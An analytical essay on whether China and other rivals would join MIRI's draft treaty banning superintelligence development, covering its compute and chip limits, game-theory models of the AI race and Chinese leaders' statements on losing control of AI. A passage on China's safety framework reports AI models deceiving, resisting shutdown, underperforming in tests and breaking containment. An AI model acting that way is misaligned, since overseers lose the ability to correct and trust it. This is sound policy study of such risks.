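# Whether China and other rival states would join an international ban on superintelligence development

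## The proposed ban and what a state would accept by joining

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several AI companies say they aim to. Some researchers believe that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would escape human control and probably cause human extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, holds this view more firmly than most. According to MIRI (2025), its main work from 2000 to about 2022 was technical research on how to build such systems without catastrophe. Since then it has turned to warning people about the danger.

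MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case for a ban in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That November, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a model treaty with fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a worldwide stop to advances in general AI capability (the "halt", or "ban"). The halt would have no end date and could last for decades.

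The usual objection is that rival states would not cooperate. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, holds that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, is more concerned about cheating, and writes that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, reply that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. These positions are hard to judge without knowing what a government would be signing, and the draft agreement is detailed enough for a close legal reading.

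### Training runs and chips

Article II defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so in practice the ban relies on numerical limits. If someone exceeds them without authorisation, the parties will presume that the aim was to build superintelligence.

The limits apply to compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI, which can be measured in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A model gets its abilities from training, and more compute in training has generally produced more capable models. Scher and colleagues would rather cap capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

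Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must disclose the code, the data and an estimate of the compute, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, either of whom can refuse. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. For models that predate the agreement, a separate rule caps further training at 10²³ FLOP. The weights of many such models are already public, so a treaty cannot stop people from using them, but states can try to prevent large modifications.

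How long it takes to reach these numbers depends on how many chips one has. The draft uses Nvidia's H100 as its reference chip, and the times below assume that the chips run at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registering such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | day 1 |
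| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

A large data centre could break the cap in an afternoon, so the cap is worth little unless somebody is watching the chips.

The cap is also low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. According to MIRI's *Summary*, about 30 models are above 10²⁵. A signatory would give up the right to repeat training runs its companies had already completed, and to attempt larger ones. Scher and colleagues defend the low cap as a safety margin against better algorithms and point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of capital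 ships.

Article V requires any cluster of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a declared facility open to monitoring. That much hardware cost around $500,000 in 2025 and is about what a well-funded university lab runs. Each state has 120 days to find its clusters, move them where necessary, and file a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers. It must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chip. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Private owners keep their hardware, and those whose small clusters have to move can still use them remotely.

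Article V allows 120 days for every covered cluster, but the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips could take up to two years, according to the appendix on locating chips. A state that followed the appendix in good faith could therefore be in breach of Article V by the fifth month.

Article VI covers new chips. Factories that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips, and the agreement's governing council may cap the world's annual output. Sales of AI chips between members carry a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment need the consent of every council member. The United States could therefore still block the sale of a lithography machine to a Chinese factory after both countries had signed.

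### Research, and what stays legal

Limits on compute become less effective if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the hundredfold gap between the two thresholds would close in a little over four years, and a run small enough to need no permission could then reach a capability that had originally required a run at the legal maximum. Progress also comes in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs about sevenfold by itself.

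Article VIII restricts research into four things: training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper, ways of spreading training across scattered sites, better ways of making AI chips, and better chip designs. The inspection body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which may continue under monitoring, and "banned" work, which nobody may fund, teach, publish or host. Each state must set up or empower an agency to enforce these rules, with penalties severe enough to deter violations. In the United States, the constitutional basis for such restrictions is doubtful. Nuclear secrecy law is a precedent, but in 1979 the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*, which planned to print the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, and the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy violates free speech.

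Much AI use and research would remain legal. People could keep using the chatbots and other models that exist when the agreement takes effect, and companies could keep selling access to them from monitored data centres. Hobbyists with a few chips would see little change. Research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science or industrial robots would stay legal, and the draft encourages it. Self-driving cars and medical technology could get exemptions from the 10²⁴ cap.

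The ban would leave states free to run existing models because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that those models were not capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They accept that a model able to automate a substantial part of AI research would need controls on its use as well as its training. Models have advanced since that judgement, so a government signing later should expect less freedom to run existing models than the 2025 text offers.

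### Who decides

Two bodies run the agreement. The Coalition Technical Body is the inspectorate. It keeps the chip registers, coordinates monitoring, maintains the list of permitted training techniques and proposes changes to the limits. In an emergency, its Director-General can immediately change the thresholds for thirty days. An Executive Council sits above it, with the United States and China as initial members. The Council acts by consensus, and either member can veto a decision of the technical body.

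The Council must unanimously approve each challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected secret site. Read literally, this rule lets the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory, though no other state can. If either did so, the remaining safeguards would be continuous monitoring of declared sites, each superpower's own intelligence services, and the clause on protective actions described below.

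Any other state that joins has a much weaker position than the two Council members, which can amend the agreement without its consent. It cannot amend the agreement itself. A French company, for example, would need both an American and a Chinese signature to train a model at 10²³ FLOP in France. In return, France would not have to contribute to the regular budget, which only Council members fund.

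*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier text published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same compute and chip limits but distributes power differently. It creates a central International Superintelligence Agency under a council of fifteen: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A simple majority of the council can order a challenge inspection, and any single party can block an amendment by objecting. A medium-sized training run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency may extend the deadline. The research restrictions are broader and cover all work on kinds of AI other than machine learning. The earlier text is clearly better for a middle-sized country, but the United States and China have reason to prefer the later one because nobody can outvote them under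 it.

### Outsiders, and the way out

Members must help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop a non-member from developing superintelligence. They may sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members only in exceptional cases. Even ordinary processors need export authorisation if they are made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which includes the chips in phones and laptops. Non-members could still rent monitored chips over the internet, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members might withdraw that access too.

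Article XII permits "protective actions" against anyone, member or not, where there is credible evidence of work towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These range from sanctions and visa bans to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities. Members also promise not to retaliate against measured actions of this kind. A government that signs therefore accepts that others may, in some circumstances, lawfully attack data centres on its soil. The Council reviews whether the force used was proportionate.

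A state may withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording familiar from arms-control treaties. During those 12 months it must hand over or disable all its covered clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and after leaving it remains open to protective actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. They have in mind North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme. But making it so hard to leave also makes joining a bigger decision, especially for a government that doubts the danger and wants to keep its options open.

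### Why two countries come first

The draft begins with the United States and China because they lead the field and because a halt by either alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but no others were bound, the next developer might take a couple of years to reach the same point.

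Scher and colleagues expect the two to draw in nearly every other state. Members can own and buy AI chips and may gain security benefits, while states that decline face the export ban and possibly sanctions. The Council could also offer seats to countries with particular power or leverage over AI development. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly sign alongside Beijing. It might instead accept inspections through a side arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. They admit that the permanent members of the Security Council and other strong states will join only if it suits their security and economic interests.

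They also do not expect anyone to sign the full text straight away. In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) quoted Senator Bernie Sanders as saying there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the US Senate. The draft's appendix sketches a slower route. The two governments would start with a joint declaration and domestic tracking of chips, then add secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and only then negotiate binding limits. A government that stopped after the early steps would have given up very little.

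### Refusing, complying and cheating

A state can respond to the full agreement in three ways. The first is to refuse and become a holdout. A holdout keeps its freedom to develop AI, but it loses its foreign supply of chips and faces the threat of Article XII. These consequences are serious for a country that imports its chips, but less so for one that makes its own, as China increasingly does. A member that withdraws with proper notice ends up in the same position, but without its hardware.

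A state can join and comply, which means giving up frontier AI development and accepting foreign inspectors in exchange for assurance that its rivals have done the same.

A state could also join and then defect, breaking the agreement openly or in secret. A secret programme would need unregistered chips and researchers willing to keep quiet, and a small one might gain little. A training run on a thousand hidden H100s would exceed the legal cap in 12 days, but the resulting model would be weaker than those already in general use in 2025, unless the state also had better algorithms. A run a hundred times larger would take more than three years on the same chips. Other members should therefore worry most about cheating that is either large, and so hard to hide, or based on a research breakthrough that needs few chips and few people. Scher and colleagues concede that such small research efforts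 would be much harder to detect.

They name holdouts and covert state projects as two ways the agreement could fail. The two are connected because a government that suspects a hidden programme elsewhere may wonder whether it would be safer to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence itself.

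## MIRI's argument, and when racing stops being rational

MIRI expects rival governments to join a halt because they want to survive, and does not count on their goodwill. Its premise is that building a superintelligence risks extinction for the builders as well as everyone else.

In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), MIRI's chief executive Malo Bourgon says the danger comes mainly from how little developers understand the AI systems they produce through training. They cannot see which goals a system has picked up, so they correct the bad behaviour they notice without knowing whether they have dealt with its cause. That is tolerable in a chatbot, but with a system far cleverer than any human, developers would be risking everyone's lives on the assumption that it will behave as well as it did in testing.

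MIRI also argues that one uncontrolled superintelligence anywhere would endanger every country, however careful the others had been. A government that accepted both claims and wanted to survive would have nothing to gain from racing, since, in Bourgon's words, "nobody wins in a race to be the first to lose control". It would gain little by stopping alone, because its rivals would carry on, so it should want an agreement that stops everyone.

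The reasoning is hard to fault if extinction is certain, but Bourgon puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 75% or more on some days and 25% on others. At 25%, an attempt to build superintelligence would have a three in four chance of leaving somebody in control of the most powerful technology ever built. Bourgon considers even a risk approaching 10% unacceptable, and says he would worry about boarding a plane with a 25% chance of crashing. Most people would refuse to board, but a government might accept the same risk from superintelligence if it feared what a rival would do after building it first.

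### Enemies who became allies

MIRI also appeals to history. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), by David Abecassis of its Technical Governance Team, lists seven cases in which rivals, even states and factions at war with each other, joined forces against a common threat.

| Coalition | Common enemy | What its members set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Hellenic League, 481–479 BC | Persia | Athens and Sparta were competing to dominate Greece, and several member cities were at war with each other |
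| Holy League, 1571–1573 | Ottoman Empire | Venice and Spain were rivals in the Mediterranean, and Venice often traded with the Ottomans |
| Crimean War alliance, 1854–1856 | Russia | Britain and France had been enemies in the Napoleonic Wars, which ended 39 years earlier |
| Allied Powers, 1914–1918 | Central Powers | Russia and Japan had fought a war nine years earlier |
| Allies, 1939–1945 | Axis | Western capitalist states and the Soviet Union were ideological opponents |
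| Second United Front, 1936–1946 | Japan | Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war |
| Coalition against Islamic State, 2014–2019 | Islamic State | The United States and Iran fought on the same side in Iraq, and Turkey fought the same enemy as the YPG, a Kurdish force that it considers terrorist |

The list is good evidence that hatred and distrust need not prevent an alliance, but weaker evidence that one would form in time. The Soviet Union joined the fight against Germany after Germany invaded it in June 1941. Two years earlier, when the danger was already plain to many, Britain and France failed to reach an agreement with Stalin, who signed a pact with Hitler instead. Abecassis concedes that the AI threat may not look clear, external or beatable, and hopes it will become clear soon enough.

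A bigger difference is that each prospective ally in the AI case can build superintelligence itself, and may hope to own it, whereas Sparta could not acquire the Persian army by moving faster than Athens. Abecassis also notes that coalitions last only as long as the threat. The longest on his list lasted ten years, and the halt might have to last for decades.

A reader commenting on MIRI's essay suggests that a coalition could form even among governments that do not expect extinction, because an opponent with an obedient superintelligence would be frightening enough. But that fear gives a government much more reason to stop its opponent than to stop its own development.

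### "China won't slow down"

The journalist Derek Thompson often hears an opposing argument from people in and around the AI industry. As *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes it, America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does. They conclude that America can't slow down, because China won't.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes two defenders of this view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks any treaty would be unstable because leaders who take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling a few months behind could leave them behind permanently. The commentator Hunter Ash argues that a state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a state that kept its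 promise would have nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

A Chinese official could make Thompson's four-step argument with the two countries' names swapped, and each government's refusal would then confirm the other's fears. Whether they are stuck depends on what each would do if it expected the other to hold back.

### A game with two states

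The essay answers with a simple game, and made-up numbers make it easy to follow. Two states each choose to race or to hold back. If both hold back, nothing changes, and each scores 0. The first to build a superintelligence it can control scores 10 and the loser scores −10. If the winner loses control, both score −100. Call the chance of that q, and suppose for now that it is the same whoever races. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. The average scores are then:

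- racing alone: 10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q
- both racing: 0(1 − q) − 100q = −100q
- holding back while the other races: −10(1 − q) − 100q = −10 − 90q

Racing alone beats mutual restraint, which scores 0, only if 10 − 110q is above zero. That requires q to be below 10/110, or about 9%.

| Risk of catastrophe (q) | Racing alone | Both racing | Holding back against a racer | Confidence needed that the other will hold back |
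|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | −5 | −14.5 | no level is enough |
| 10% | −1 | −10 | −19 | 90% |
| 20% | −12 | −20 | −28 | 40% |
| 50% | −45 | −50 | −55 | 10% |

At 5% the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that races scores 4.5 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and −5 instead of −14.5 if its rival races. Since racing is better for each state whatever the other does, both race and score −5, although both would score 0 if they held back. A promise to hold back, without enforcement, wouldn't change this, because each state would gain by breaking it.

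At 20%, a state no longer gains by racing when its rival holds back. It scores −12 by racing and 0 by holding back too. If the rival races, the state still does better to race too, scoring −20 instead of −28. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other and both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

Let p be the chance that a state's rival holds back. If the state also holds back, it scores −28(1 − p) on average, and if it races, it scores −12p − 20(1 − p). The two are equal when 12p = 8(1 − p), so holding back scores better when p is above 40%. For any risk q above the 9% line, the threshold for p is (1 − q)/(10q).

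A risk above 9% does not make a treaty easy. At 10%, restraint can hold, but only if each government is 90% sure that the other will hold back. On these numbers, Martin and Kelly are right about mutual restraint only if the risk is above 9% and each side is sure enough of the other.

The second step of Thompson's argument is sound in both games, since racing scores better against a rival that will certainly race at any risk below 100%. The claim that "China won't" is less secure. If China sees the same payoffs, the claim holds below 9% risk whatever America does. Above 9%, China's choice depends partly on what it expects America to do.

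### Changing the numbers

The scores are invented, so it matters which conclusions survive when they change. The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Risk above which mutual restraint can hold | Confidence needed at a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 40% |
| Catastrophe scores −1,000 | 1% | 4% |
| Catastrophe scores −20 | 33% | no level is enough |
| Winning scores 100 | 50% | no level is enough |
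| Losing scores −50 | 9% | 67% |
| Losing scores −100, as bad as extinction | 9% | 79% |
| Mutual restraint scores −5 | 14% | 53% |

Ash's figure of 50% applies only if winning is as good as extinction is bad. A reader of the essay pointed out that a leader might see a very large personal benefit in getting a superintelligence quickly, in the hope that it would cure ageing.

The score for losing does not affect the 9% line, as the essay also notes, because a state that races alone cannot lose. Fear of defeat therefore never turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make a state harder to reassure. A government that considers subjugation as bad as extinction needs to be 79% sure that its rival won't race, instead of 40%.

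The last row reflects Salib's objection that China will not accept permanent second place. If a halt locks in a rival's lead, mutual restraint is worth less than 0 to the trailing state. In this example, that makes agreement harder but does not rule it out.

The assumption of equal risk also matters. Suppose a government puts the risk at 20% if it wins and 40% if its rival does. Holding back against a racer then scores −46 and mutual racing −29, so the confidence it needs that its rival will hold back rises from 40% to 59%. If competition instead makes both sides careless, so that the risk is 20% with one racer but 30% with two, mutual racing scores −30, worse than the −28 from letting the rival win. A government that believed this would hold back whatever its rival did, though a president would probably find the decision hard to explain.

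### What the published models add

In the earliest of these models, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each team chooses how careful to be, and being careful slows it down. The danger is greatest when the teams are nearly level, because a small cut in safety can then decide the race. More teams and more hostility between them also increase the danger. Less obviously, so can knowing how far the others have got. But the model assumes that a catastrophe is never worse than total defeat by a hated rival, so it leaves out the main reason a state might prefer to stop.

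Katzke and Futerman (2024) put that reason at the centre of *The Manhattan Trap*. They call the situation a trust dilemma, or assurance game, and illustrate it with scores of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 when both race and 0 for holding back against a racer. With those scores, restraint is the better choice if a state is more than about 11% confident that its rival will also hold back. Another example in the paper is much less favourable to restraint. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it counts Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. It therefore builds, because the 10% risk is smaller than the 20% risk. It would stop only if it were more than 90% sure that China would stop too.

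Two papers from RAND, an American research organisation, use game theory to study the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, finds that the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the risk of misalignment outweighs the advantage of moving first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding dangers that accumulate over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

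A more detailed model comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. They give racing a 15% risk of catastrophe and let one state lead the other. They then ask how bad the catastrophe must be, compared with the benefit of winning safely, before each state pauses. Four outcomes are possible:

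- both states race, because they fear defeat more than catastrophe;
- both would pause if each could trust the other, as in the assurance game;
- both pause regardless;
- the leader pauses and the state behind races, hoping to overtake.

The formulas give two thresholds when the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Trust could support a pause once a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state would pause even if the other raced. The scores in the simple game above give a ratio of 4.5, so whether those states pause depends on trust.

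If one state's lead is large enough that it would win nine times in ten when both make the same choice, it pauses whatever the other does once the catastrophe is about as bad as winning is good. The state behind pauses only once the catastrophe is about 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. Between those thresholds, only the leader pauses. This result counts against the expectation that China would follow if the United States paused first.

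That depends on what a pause means. In this model, a state that pauses can still win, more slowly but without risk, so the leader gives up little by pausing. Under MIRI's halt, nobody wins while the halt lasts. In the simple game, where a state that holds back while its rival races always loses, the leader is harder to persuade. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning a two-way race that carries a 20% risk, it needs to be 52% confident that its rival will also hold back, while the trailing state needs to be only 21% confident.

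### Why a bigger catastrophe may not help

In nearly all these models, a worse catastrophe makes restraint more attractive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It considers two states that are already racing and must decide when to deploy an AGI. If the AGI goes wrong, both states suffer equally, whichever one deployed it. The harm from a catastrophe therefore cancels out when a state compares deploying with waiting, and only the prize affects its decision.

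If the prize is worth 10, development costs 1, and deployment carries a 20% risk of a catastrophe worth −100, then deploying first has an expected value of 8 − 20 − 1 = −13. Letting the rival deploy has an expected value of −20. A rational state therefore deploys, although it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls the range of such cases the "suicide region" and shows that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He also expects that smaller AI disasters would not slow the race, since they would leave the prize intact.

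The algebra is right, and the same cancellation occurs in the simple game. A state facing a racer scores −20 or −28, and both figures include the same 20 points of expected catastrophe. But Tan takes the rival's racing as given, so his states never compare deploying with a world in which nobody deploys, the outcome a treaty offers. His result therefore leaves open whether a halt is possible, but it shows that fear alone can do little to prevent racing once each side has decided that the other will not stop.

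Tan's second point is harder to answer. A state that thinks itself more careful than its rival has an extra incentive to go first, equal to the harm of a catastrophe multiplied by how much less likely it thinks it is to cause one. If the harm is 100 and the difference is 20 percentage points, the extra incentive is 20, twice the value of the prize. The people most afraid of disaster may therefore be the most eager to race, and Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of leading AI companies. One of his remedies is to share the prize. In his model, neither state has a reason to deploy first if the one that comes second is sure of getting half.

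### How much would the winner get?

The case for racing depends on the size of that prize. According to an essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Bostrom introduced the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean a technological lead big enough for complete world domination. A superintelligence might cripple an enemy's military command through cyberattacks, or improve itself so quickly, perhaps within weeks or hours, that nobody could catch up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the idea spread among American officials after ChatGPT's release, along with the belief that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly. The idea became a reason to stop China from reaching AGI first.

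Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real but that he doubts superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage. According to Sheehan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave the country permanently subservient. Sheehan says nuclear security specialists find that claim very hard to accept.

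According to Katzke and Futerman, the jump in military power would have to be sudden, because rivals would otherwise keep pace or step in. It would also have to remove a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. These conditions are demanding, so Sheehan's doubt seems reasonable, though nobody has experience of what a superintelligence could do.

If he is right, an agreement should be easier. In the simple game, reducing the value of winning to 3 and of losing to −3 lowers the risk threshold from 9% to about 3%, and the confidence needed at a 20% risk from 40% to 12%. But someone who doubts that a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear-armed state may also doubt that it could kill everyone. If the stakes of winning, losing and catastrophe all shrink by the same proportion, the thresholds do not change.

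Katzke and Futerman instead accept that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and argue that this is a reason not to race. If winning would bring such an advantage, a rival has a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. Secrecy is unlikely to prevent this, since such a large project would be hard to hide. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, and propose a system of deterrence based on that expectation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

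The risk of war can change the game's outcome by itself. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, racing alone scored 4.5. If racing alone also has a 10% chance of provoking a war that ends the race and scores −50, its score falls to about −1. Restraint then becomes possible even for governments that think loss of control is unlikely.

Winning might also be bad for the winner's own country. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people in charge of a superintelligence would have as decisive an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. They think American democracy might not survive that. But a leader who expected to be one of those few people might still want to win.

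### Low estimates and short horizons

A government can most easily end up below the 9% line by thinking the danger is small. Expert estimates vary enough that a politician could cite them to justify either racing or stopping. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%, which would make the simple game a prisoner's dilemma. Their own 15% figure also covers lesser disasters, such as a permanent loss of human control. In surveys covering over 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Bourgon himself told Clearer Thinking that wanting America to dominate AI is fairly reasonable for someone who leaves out the big risks.

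Leaders may also discount a distant disaster. Suppose the benefits of winning would arrive during a president's term and the catastrophe later, so the president gives the catastrophe a quarter of its full weight. The risk needed to deter racing then rises from 9% to 29%, and a 20% risk is no longer enough. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats each country as a single rational actor, while American governments face a presidential election every four years. Abecassis points to the Second World War, which at its peak cost the United States more than 40% of annual GDP, as proof that countries will spend heavily to avert a threat, but voters could already see that threat in their daily newspapers.

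Racing stops being rational only if both governments put the risk above the threshold. If Washington puts it at 20% and Beijing at 5%, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington's best reply is to race as well. Abecassis considers it plausible that one of the two will be fairly confident that superintelligence means extinction, while the other has enough doubt to hesitate. On the numbers used here, the more doubtful government would still have to put the risk above 9%, and each government would have to know that the other was above that level.

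## What Chinese leaders say about losing control of AI

Whether China would refrain from developing superintelligence depends partly on how dangerous its leaders think it is. They do not publish estimates of the risk, so outsiders have to infer their beliefs from speeches, technical standards and Party journals.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo last updated in October, collects the most encouraging statements. MIRI presents them as evidence that China has been willing to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. The speakers range from Xi Jinping to university professors, and only some speak for the Party. Several quotations also read differently when the surrounding sentences are included.

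### Xi Jinping in Shanghai

Xi raised the danger of losing control of AI in his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, knows of no earlier time he had done so, though in January he had raised the danger of losing control of future technologies in general. She notes that his fullest remarks on AI had previously come in closed Politburo study sessions, of which outsiders see only summaries.

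MIRI quotes Xi's calls to "forestall loss of control" and to keep AI "always under human control". Both phrases appear in the official bilingual text of Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance* (2026). The Chinese sentence behind the first phrase says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures against loss of control (失控, *shikong*). The English loses this link between speed and safeguards. Xi takes the speed as given and wants the safeguards to keep up with it.

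Risk was the second of Xi's four points. The first was to "seize this rare, historic opportunity" by sharing technology and putting AI to work in every industry. Right after the words on human control, where MIRI's quotation stops, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint Chinese officials often direct at American export controls. He also compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". Two days later Xinhua, the state news agency, explained in *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) ("Strengthen risk awareness, ensure AI is safe and controllable") that the aim was not to shackle AI development.

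The warning still marks a change. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, says that safety used to come near the bottom of leaders' speeches. While Chinese models lagged, she says, officials thought the dangers of the models themselves were distant and that regulating how companies used them was enough. Now that Chinese models are near the frontier, Beijing has more reason to discuss safety, and more to gain abroad from doing so. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

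### The premier, a vice premier and an ambassador

Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second in the Politburo Standing Committee, told the same conference in July 2025 that countries should agree on a global governance framework for AI as soon as possible. He does not mention any danger in the sentence MIRI quotes.

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang was blunter at the World Economic Forum in January 2025. He said that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would see a "gray rhino", an obvious and serious threat that people ignore. This is closer to MIRI's argument than anything in Xi's speech, because Ding blamed the race itself. But in the passage MIRI quotes, he did not specify the threat, and the remedy he offered was "robust rules" agreed under the United Nations. He still hoped to benefit from AI, saying that with those rules it would become Ali Baba's treasure cave and not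 Pandora's box.

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in July 2023 that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". He was talking about testing AI systems throughout their life cycle, so he meant switching off a system that misbehaves, not preventing anyone from building another. Zhang was speaking for the government, but the speech is more than three years old.

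The firmest commitment in the memo is Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. That agreement does not restrict AI development. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the foreign ministry supported United Nations discussions about an international institution to govern AI. This is more relevant to a treaty, but MIRI quotes nothing from the ministry about what such an institution might forbid.

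### The standards body and the Party journal

Chinese institutions often repeat a leader's phrases word for word, so their own additions can be more informative than the rest of the text. For example, the preface to the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens with a sentence copied exactly from Xi's speech. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

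TC260 goes further than he does. It writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. It says that whether the speed and direction of this process might exceed human foresight and control "demands attention and vigilance". MIRI's quotation matches the Chinese. MIRI also reports that TC260 lists disobedience and deception among the risks of AI models, and that it covers industry reports of models resisting shutdown, deliberately underperforming in tests and breaking out of containment. MIRI worries about much the same behaviours.

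On the next page, though, TC260 calls promoting innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), and risk prevention its starting point and goal. The framework is also more guidance than law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the annual updates as a way for the Cyberspace Administration to keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules. The updates do show how expert opinion is changing. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found growing concern about loss of control in the previous edition.

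The strongest official language appeared in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, a month after MIRI last updated its memo. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

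According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Some Chinese readers take the key term, 智能爆发, to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, but the warning about survival is the same in either translation. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?") (Qiushi, 2026), so it was not an editor's slip. However, jacquesthibs cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

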